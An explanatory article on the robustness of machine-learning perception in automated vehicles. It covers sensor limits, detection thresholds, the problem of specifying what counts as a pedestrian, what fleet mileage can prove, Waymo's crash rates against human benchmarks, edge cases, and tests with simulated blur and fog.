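# Robustness of machine-learning perception in automated vehicles and its place in safety assurance

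## How automated vehicles perceive the road

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Perception turns data from cameras, lidar (ranging by laser) and radar into the objects, positions, speeds and road layout that the software needs to steer and brake sensibly. Most of this work now relies on machine learning. Engineers tune a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values, on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a cyclist looks like. The result often works very well, but it can still miss a person in low sun or fog even when every part of the car works as built. The possibility of such failures complicates safety assurance, which means giving good grounds for believing that a vehicle is safe enough to use.

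### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The cameras record her as a small patch of pixels. A few dozen laser pulses bounce back from her coat, and the radar picks up a faint echo. Sensor fusion combines these into one estimate of the scene, and a detection network outputs a box around her, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

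The confidence score should not be read as a probability, even though it looks like one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study from the supplier Bosch, notes that such scores are typically poorly calibrated. Calibration also gets worse on inputs outside the training data, where an accurate measure of uncertainty would be most useful.

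One detection locates a person only at a single moment. Tracking software links the bounding boxes from successive frames to estimate the person's direction and speed, and it continues to follow them if the detector misses them in one frame. Prediction software then estimates where the person could be over the next few seconds, planning software computes a path and speed that keep clear of them, and control software turns the plan into brake pressure.

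The car covers about 14 metres every second, and firm braking takes roughly another 14 metres, so the whole chain has a little under two seconds. Computing speed need not be the bottleneck. *A look under our trunk* (2026), from the American robotaxi operator Waymo, describes onboard decisions that take milliseconds. Intermittent detection can use up the available time instead. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may detect an object only sporadically over a short stretch of video in which the images hardly change. The tracker then has to wait for more frames or act on what may be noise. If no box ever appears, the car will not brake for her, even if all the later stages work perfectly.

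### What the sensors measure

A camera measures incoming light in enough detail and colour to tell a red signal from a green one or to read a sign. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from geometry. Cameras work less well in darkness or glare, or with raindrops, road grime or ice on the lens.

Lidar emits its own laser light, so it works by day or night. It times the return of laser pulses (some designs measure a shift in frequency) and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, and absorptive surfaces reflect little light. Highly reflective signs can distort the points around them. Waymo (2026) lists this distortion and heavy road spray among the problems it redesigned its sixth-generation lidar to avoid.

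Radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures range and relative speed, largely regardless of light and weather. Its resolution is coarse, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces can create ghost targets. According to *AD²* (2026), metal returns a strong signal while wood is virtually transparent. A person beside a parked van returns a far weaker signal than the van.

Reviewers do not quite agree on how badly weather hurts each sensor. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates cameras poor in both rain and fog, lidar medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives lidar a flat "poor" for bad weather of every kind. These are summary verdicts, and the answer for a given car depends on the particular device and on how thick the fog is. Both tables do suggest a limit to sensor fusion, though. A second sensor helps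 most when its weaknesses differ from the first one's, and fog degrades cameras and lidar together. (Whether cameras alone can be enough is a live dispute between Waymo, which uses all three sensors, and Tesla, which relies on cameras.)

All of this can happen when every part is working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) distinguishes faults in the strict sense, such as a laser emitter losing power, from environmental limitations, such as fog in front of a working lidar. Both can thin out the point cloud, but they are covered by different safety standards.

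### Separate modules or one network

The chain that handled the pedestrian was modular. Detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control each had a defined job and output. Engineers who know which objects are in a scene can therefore compare them with the detector's list and find any that are missing. Early systems went further and used separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement unmaintainable at scale.

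An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the choice by saying that modular code was much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". In an end-to-end model, the woman at the kerb may never appear as an object with a label and a position. Testers then can't check a list of detected objects to see whether she is missing, and must judge the resulting path instead.

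In practice the two designs overlap. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network whose training signals run through all its components, as in an end-to-end model. The network still outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks the paths it proposes. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has argued that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not specify its architecture. Waymo also told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar. That judgement draws on long experience, but it is not conclusive, and as Axios observed, it also suits the company with the longest head start. The reporter at Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than either camp admits. Wayve's own diagram, for instance, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

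### Who covers for a miss

The consequences of a perception error depend heavily on whether a human is supposed to be watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), are driver assistance: the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADSs), which do the whole driving task within their limits with no human driver supervising.

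The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same vehicle can operate at different levels on different stretches of road. It also does not depend on how people behave, so a driver who stops watching while an assistance feature is on still has the role of driver.

Tesla now has both driver-assistance and automated driving products. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the company's Robotaxis as running ADS in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the Cybercabs that entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026 have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. If an FSD (Supervised) car fails to detect the woman at the kerb, the driver may still brake in time, but a Cybercab's occupants have no pedal with which to do so.

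The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions it is designed for, such as urban streets below 60 km/h without snow. These conditions are hard to specify fully. Abrecht and colleagues consider a single intersection, where illumination, weather, and the colour and texture of every object all matter to a camera. The combinations are practically endless, so an ODD can only be a coarse description in words. "Light fog" may be inside the domain, but the phrase covers a wide range of images, and the detector may cope with some of them and fail on others.

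### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector produces many candidate boxes, most with low scores, so engineers set a confidence threshold and the system discards every box below it. Two kinds of error remain: misses, where the system does not report a real object, and false alarms, where it reports an object that is not there. A false alarm can make a car brake hard unnecessarily with traffic close behind.

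The detection rate is the share of real objects that the system detects. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Lowering the threshold raises the first and usually lowers the second, as these invented figures for a test set with 100 pedestrians show:

| Confidence threshold | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 60 | 96% | 62% |
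| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 78 | 22 | 5 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 1 | 55% | 98% |

Every row uses the same network. When the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the network detects six more pedestrians but raises 42 more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both missed pedestrians and false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little unless the number of false alarms at the same threshold is reported with it.

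Researchers often compress the whole trade-off into one number, average precision. They sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision *p* against detection rate *r*, and take the area under the curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

A perfect detector scores 1. Benchmarks commonly average scores over object classes. Each benchmark must also define when a predicted box counts as correct, for example when its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

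Average precision is useful for ranking models but is a poor guide to safety. A car's detector runs at a chosen confidence threshold, and two detectors with equal average precision can miss very different numbers of people at that threshold. The measure also gives a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one 8 metres away. Abrecht and colleagues object to such averaging because it can hide failures on the objects that matter most to the driving task.

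A detector that misses a person in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next, because whatever caused the miss is often still there. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector with a 90% detection rate would miss the same person in three consecutive frames only once in a thousand tries, and tracking would cover nearly every gap. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a NASA workshop talk by a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, showed a detector missing one person who stood next to a light pole and another who stood in front of a dark vehicle. Such a miss can last as long as the person stays in that position.

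### Three ways to fall short

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs differ from the data engineers used to train and tune it. Inputs can differ in various ways, which call for different tests.

Input is degraded when the scene is ordinary but the data are poor, for example because of fog, blur, noise or a lost frame. Researchers imitate this by applying controlled degradations, called corruptions, to good recordings.

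Sensor data can be clear and still contain objects that the perception system was not trained on. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, many detection datasets contained none, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such a dataset to label the riders as pedestrians. That mistake is tolerable for avoiding a collision unless the prediction software then assumes that the rider is moving at walking pace. An input like this, which differs from the training data, is called out-of-distribution. An edge case is a situation that the training data lack or under-represent, whether or not people consider it rare, and there seems to be a long tail of them.

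In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes an object, scene or signal, for instance by placing a printed patch that makes a network miss a stop sign. Engineers can estimate how often fog occurs, but an attacker looks for the worst input available, so good average performance on randomly chosen scenes gives little assurance against an attack.

Improving a network in one respect does not necessarily improve it in others. According to Abrecht and colleagues, training a network to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on normal images or its robustness to some corruptions.

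### The missing specification

Safety engineers ordinarily start from a written requirement and trace it through design and code to a test. This works for control software, where a requirement such as "The car shall not exceed the speed limit set for it" refers to measurable quantities and a program can enforce it. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that the desired properties of data-driven control can typically be stated precisely in mathematical terms, while those of perception cannot.

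In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask how one would specify what counts as a pedestrian. A rule that looks for an upright figure on two legs, travelling on foot, would miss a wheelchair user, a child crouching behind a ball and a man carrying a mattress. People learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part, which is why engineers turned to machine learning for this task.

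Training examples then take the place of the requirement. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, call training data the "de facto requirements" and ask how anyone would know that they are complete. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept training data as a substitute for a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains, with no guarantee that these are representative. Two networks can also fit the same data equally well but fail on different inputs.

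A reviewer cannot make up for a missing specification by reading the program, because the learned function consists of numerical weights and no line among them deals with wheelchairs. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the software methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, would still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply to it.

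Koopman's 2018 talk described the same problem for each part of the pipeline. Traditional software validation could handle the interface to the vehicle, and control software had its own established validation methods. For randomised and heuristic algorithms, such as path planners that generate many candidate routes and pick one, he proposed a run-time safety envelope, which is a simple, conventionally written checker that steps in when the planner's output leaves a region known to be safe. The slide marked validation of the machine-learned part with three question marks.

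Engineers have now written testable requirements for machine-learning perception. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a requirement that a detector identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, extends requirements of this kind to the dataset, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The dataset leaves out heavy snowfall because the system's operational design domain (ODD) does. This is progress because testers can now fail a system against a written requirement, but what counts as a "pedestrian" still depends on the dataset.

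Waymo now also uses a learned model to generate its driving paths. It describes the layer that checks those paths against physical limits and traffic laws as AI-based too, which makes it quite different from Koopman's simple conventional checker. Any checker, however well built, also needs accurate information about what is on the road. If it takes its list of objects from the same perception software that missed the woman at the kerb, it will approve a path that hits her.

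## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Nobody can write down everything that counts as a pedestrian, or tell from a detector's weights which pedestrians it will miss. An alternative is to drive the cars on public roads and count the crashes. The advantage over designed tests is that road driving includes situations no engineer thought of. But the most serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a fleet has to cover an enormous distance before anyone can learn much about them.

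### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. Call the true, unknown chance of a death in any one mile *F*. If every mile carries the same chance, independently of the others, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

The higher *F* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of *F* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

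e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so F = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/n on its death rate per mile, because any higher rate would have produced at least one death with a probability of more than 95%. After 30 million miles without a death, a fleet may be extremely safe, but its owner still cannot rule out a rate of about one death every 10 million miles.

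In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

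The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 for 2022, within a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At 1.34 the bound falls to about 224 million miles, because it takes fewer miles to show that a vehicle matches a higher human rate.

Matching the average driver is also the least demanding thing one might want to show. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles for two harder tasks as well:

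| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

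The 8.8 billion figure follows from random variation in counts. A count of *x* events typically varies by about √x, so estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The 11 billion figure also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The required mileage is much lower for large improvements and rises to 215 billion if the true improvement is only 5%.

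Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Their hundred-car fleet now looks small. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would take more than fifty years. Their conclusion still holds, because Waymo collected its miles after release, while carrying passengers on public roads.

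### A new release is a different system

The derivation assumed that *F* stayed the same for all *n* miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a dependability researcher quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), describes this condition as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Automated vehicles rarely meet it because companies retrain their networks, which can change behaviour in unintended ways. For example, a detector that gets better at detecting cyclists may get worse at something else.

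On the strictest reading, the mileage count restarts at zero with every software release. At Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week, a release used for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its fatality rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

Miles driven on an earlier software release surely still count for something, because successive releases usually have much in common. How much they count depends on how sure the engineers are that the changes did no harm. The engineers have to establish that through tests and simulation, because more miles on the old release cannot show it.

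Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the programme has done so far, but it can hide a bad release. A release that tripled the injury rate while driving 5% of the miles would raise the pooled rate by only 10%. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and tries to settle it before deployment.

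A change in operating conditions, like a change in software, makes earlier miles weaker evidence. For example, miles driven in Phoenix sunshine are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform in its first winter in a snowy city.

### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a fleet can support conclusions about injuries much earlier. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own research programme, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Its crash data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and its mileage data come from the company. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

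A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, rather than the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A fleet's rate covers only its own vehicles and the miles they drive, so the per-vehicle figure is the equivalent human rate. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make the robotaxis' crash rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to the human rate as using the second.

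Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and did not do significantly worse in any crash type. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The reduction in suspected serious injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

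The newest figures come from Waymo's online data hub and run to June 2026. They use the same basic method over almost five times the distance:

| Outcome, regardless of fault | Waymo, crashed vehicles per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
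| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row looks the most impressive but is based on the fewest events, about three Waymo crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. If crashes occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also marks a case "unknown" and leaves it out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. Two or three such cases would noticeably change the estimate, but Waymo's count would still be far below the benchmark.

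An independent group reached the same conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 977 incidents that operators reported for 2021 to 2024. Many were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, so the researchers counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known operator. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall (confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% lower for injury crashes.

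### Where the comparison is open to dispute

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's hub uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and scales it up because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for underreporting. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark cuts the San Francisco reduction from 90% to about half, though this mixes two ways of counting injuries. Waymo's benchmark probably fits the streets better, and the IIHS one involves fewer adjustments. Waymo has a lower rate than either benchmark, but figures such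 as 82% or 90% apply only to the benchmark used to calculate them.

Critics also point out that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance data over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. Old cars therefore do not explain the gap, though bad drivers may explain some of it.

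Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how severe crashes were once they had happened. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and speed, which makes this adjustment less reliable. Waymo's best evidence against this objection is that crashes in which an airbag fired also fell by 82%, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the seat.

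Waymo's crash figures are evidence about its own cars in the places where they drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The cities in the data get hardly any snow, and the human mileage data cannot be adjusted for time of day. No comparable rate exists for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not miles, as IIHS explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

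The 50 million Waymo miles studied by Teoh and colleagues are also too few to show whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. The study found no fatal Waymo crash in that distance. Human drivers on the same kinds of road had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would therefore have had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles about one time in three. Waymo has now driven more than five times that distance and still says it has too few miles for a separate result on fatalities.

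### What a crash rate reveals about perception

A crash rate measures the performance of the whole car, along with the reactions of everyone around it. If the camera system misses a pedestrian at the kerb, there is no crash to report if she stays there, if she steps out but jumps back, or if the lidar detects her instead. Crash counts therefore leave out every perception error that another safeguard or luck kept from causing a crash.

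Miles driven can put an upper limit on how often perception failures lead to injuries. Waymo's safety hub lists seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271 million miles, compared with the 93 that the benchmark predicts. That is about one reported pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles from all causes, including any failures to detect people. This is a strong result for the system as a whole, and it would be hard to achieve with perception that regularly lost sight of people in the car's path.

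Engineers cannot infer the accuracy of a vehicle's detector from its crash record. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) noted that the best image classifiers of the time got more than one image in a hundred wrong, even on familiar data. At ten images a second, a classifier would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours, which is the least strict level in the aviation standards the paper lists. But engineers can make a system far more reliable than its parts by adding redundancy and limiting where it operates. A vehicle can therefore have a good crash record with a fairly error-prone detector, provided the detector's errors are brief or other sensors catch them.

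Crash types give some further evidence, and comparing them requires no mileage data. Across all operators, Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times the share they do among human drivers, depending on the definitions, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times. Cars that often failed to detect kerbs, poles or oncoming traffic would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Good planning and steady attention would also help produce it, so it can't be attributed to perception alone.

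False alarms ought to show up as rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for something that isn't there is more likely to be hit from behind. Waymo improves least on front-to-rear crashes. Injury crashes of this type fell by 48%, and they now make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. In most of its front-to-rear crashes, the other driver hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, but the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. The data show no sign of widespread phantom braking, but they are too limited to rule out a modest amount.

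Teoh and colleagues judged which vehicle struck the other from narratives the operators wrote. When Jang had a language model read such narratives, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was, apparently because of how the narratives were worded. Using the contact points directly, Jang still found that automated cars were rarely the striking vehicle in the more serious rear-end crashes. They struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with 1 for human drivers.

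### Edge cases and the heavy tail

Koopman worries mainly about situations the fleet has not yet met, which none of these statistics cover. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines edge cases by gaps in the training data, so even an ordinary object can be one. For example, a heavy parka is an edge case for a detector trained only on data collected in summer.

Some edge cases lie far from anything in the training data, such as a flooded road for a car trained on dry and wet ones. Others fall between familiar conditions. A damp road after rain is neither dry nor properly wet, and a model might arbitrarily treat it as either. A single attribute missing from the training data can be enough to cause a failure. Koopman's team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently had no training in rain or around construction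 sites, where people wear yellow so that drivers will see them, and it seems to have learned to associate the colour with road signs.

New combinations of familiar things are even harder to collect. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The objects are the same, but only the first pole is planted in the ground. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so adding examples of each object does not cover them.

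Koopman's narrower definition of an edge case is more useful than his broader one, under which any mistake by an automated vehicle, short of an equipment defect, is by definition an edge case. Detectors also miss well-represented objects in ordinary scenes, as the detection rates on any familiar test set show. If every miss is taken as proof of insufficient training, the term no longer helps anyone predict which inputs will cause trouble.

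The heavy-tail argument does not depend on the broader claim. A distribution has a heavy tail when it contains a huge number of rare events whose combined probability is too large to ignore. Each kind of event is so rare that the training data probably doesn't include it. Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which would almost certainly include no jackpot, even though jackpots matter most. Finding and fixing problems one at a time works well only if there are few kinds of problem.

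### Ten kinds of surprise or a thousand

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. There might be 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million miles, or 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. The initial danger is the same in both cases. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each kind the first time the fleet meets it.

The chance that the fleet has not yet met a given kind after *n* miles is e^(−n/m), where *m* is the average distance between appearances of that kind. Since all kinds are equally common here, the same expression gives the share of the original risk that remains:

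| Miles driven | Risk remaining with 10 kinds | Risk remaining with 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99% |
| 100 million | under 0.01% | 90% |

With 1,000 kinds of surprise, the engineers will have made about 95 successful fixes by 100 million miles, and the car will still meet a surprise every 1.1 million miles. They may not notice the problem early on. After 10 million miles, they can expect to have fixed about six kinds if there are ten in total and about ten if there are 1,000, and with counts that small, chance could easily produce either number in either case. They can eventually tell the two cases apart by whether new surprises stop arriving.

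The real risk presumably comes from a mixture of more and less frequent kinds of event. If half of it came from kinds that each appear once per 10 million miles and half from kinds that each appear once per billion, the total would fall to 45% of its initial level after 100 million miles, but only to 41% after 200 million. A company would see rapid early progress and then a plateau, even if the quality of its work stayed the same.

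The example is optimistic in assuming that every fix works. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses, and he suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove. New kinds of surprise also keep appearing as streets, vehicles and fashions change. The example is also pessimistic, because a car can handle many surprises safely without a specific fix by slowing down for an obstacle it cannot identify, and training on one odd case often helps with similar ones. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of rare surprises is.

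Waymo's measured crash rate can still be correct under this argument, because it already includes any edge case that led to a crash in those 271 million miles. It can't include kinds of edge case that have yet to appear, and a kind that occurs once per billion miles has about a 76% chance of not appearing in 271 million. If such an event injures one person, it will barely change the average, but an event that affects many cars at once, as a city-wide power cut could, is a bigger problem because it breaks the bound's assumption that miles are independent. Lohn observes that the differences among human drivers give some protection against everyone failing in the same way, and cars running the same software lack that protection.

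### Human drivers meet novelty too

Human drivers also encounter things they have never seen, and nobody requires new drivers to prove they have met every kind of obstacle. Waymo similarly argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so events that are rare for one person are routine for the fleet, and that its crash rates would not be so much lower than people's if the cars could not handle them. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which is less than 900,000 miles per lifetime. Over that distance, a person in the example above would meet about one dangerous surprise, probably too late to benefit much from the lesson, while a fleet can pass the lesson on to every car.

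Koopman accepts that human drivers have edge cases, but says they "muddle through". He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowed down because something felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road. He had no training for that scene, but he noticed that it was odd, and slowing down gave him time. He argues that machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in such situations.

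One anecdote from a careful driver who has worked on vehicle safety for thirty years does not measure human skill, and many people would have driven on. Lohn found that image classifiers lost accuracy gradually as inputs became less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. But classifying unusual images is very different from deciding how to respond to a dog.

Both positions can be true. Suppose a robotaxi meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and handles these so badly that one in ten ends in an injury crash. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's rate is about 3.1 below its human benchmark. A fleet could handle unfamiliar situations much worse than people do and still have far fewer crashes, because it does not drive drunk, speed or look at a phone. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence of its overall crash rate but poor evidence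 of how its software handles new situations, especially since that rate also reflects any help the cars received from remote staff. If the cars handle such situations worse than people do, their advantage should shrink where these are more common, as they may be in an unfamiliar city or the first heavy snow.

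## Tests with degraded camera and lidar data

To test how well a car detects people in dense fog, engineers can add fog to recordings they already have rather than wait for enough real fog, which could take months. They first run the model on the original recordings, in which people have labelled the pedestrians, cars and signs, to get a clean score. Then they apply a corruption, such as fog or blur, at several severities and rerun the model on each altered copy. The objects are still in the same places, so the labels remain valid and any drop in the score comes from the corruption. The test puts nobody at risk, and engineers can repeat it exactly on the next software release.

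### Blur, haze and false alarms

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor, Koopman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested several of the best person detectors of the time on images with common degradations. In some cases, a change that a viewer could barely see made performance collapse.

The tests measured how much the false-alarm rate would have to rise for the detector to keep detecting the same person. Blur lowers the confidence score of the box around the person, so keeping that box requires a lower confidence threshold, which produces more false alarms in all the other images. For the images that moderate blur and haze affected most, the false-alarm rate needed to keep the person rose by three to five orders of magnitude. If the original threshold gave one false alarm per 10,000 images, the new one would give between one per ten images and ten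 per image. At ten images a second, that is between one and a hundred false alarms a second, too many for any car to drive with.

These were the worst images for one detector, so they are weak evidence of average performance. But they show that a detector may miss a person in a slightly blurred image even if it finds that person easily in the clean one.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Real haze barely obscures a person five metres away but can hide one at eighty. Blending the whole image evenly with grey, the simplest way to simulate haze, ignores this effect of distance. Pezzementi and colleagues therefore used stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side, from which software can calculate the distance to each point. They used these distances to simulate both haze and defocus more realistically. In some cases they could also predict a detector's response to the depth-based versions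 without depth data, which is useful because many recordings lack it.

The usual fog model, named after Koschmieder, makes the role of distance explicit. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is the model behind Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear street images with artificial fog. For a pixel showing something at distance *d*,

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

where *J* is the clear pixel's brightness, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself and *β* is the fog's density. With *β* = 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres. A pedestrian then keeps 74% of her contrast at 10 metres, 30% at 40 metres and 9% at 80 metres. A uniform haze that is right for 40 metres is far too thick for somebody close to the car and too thin for somebody further off.

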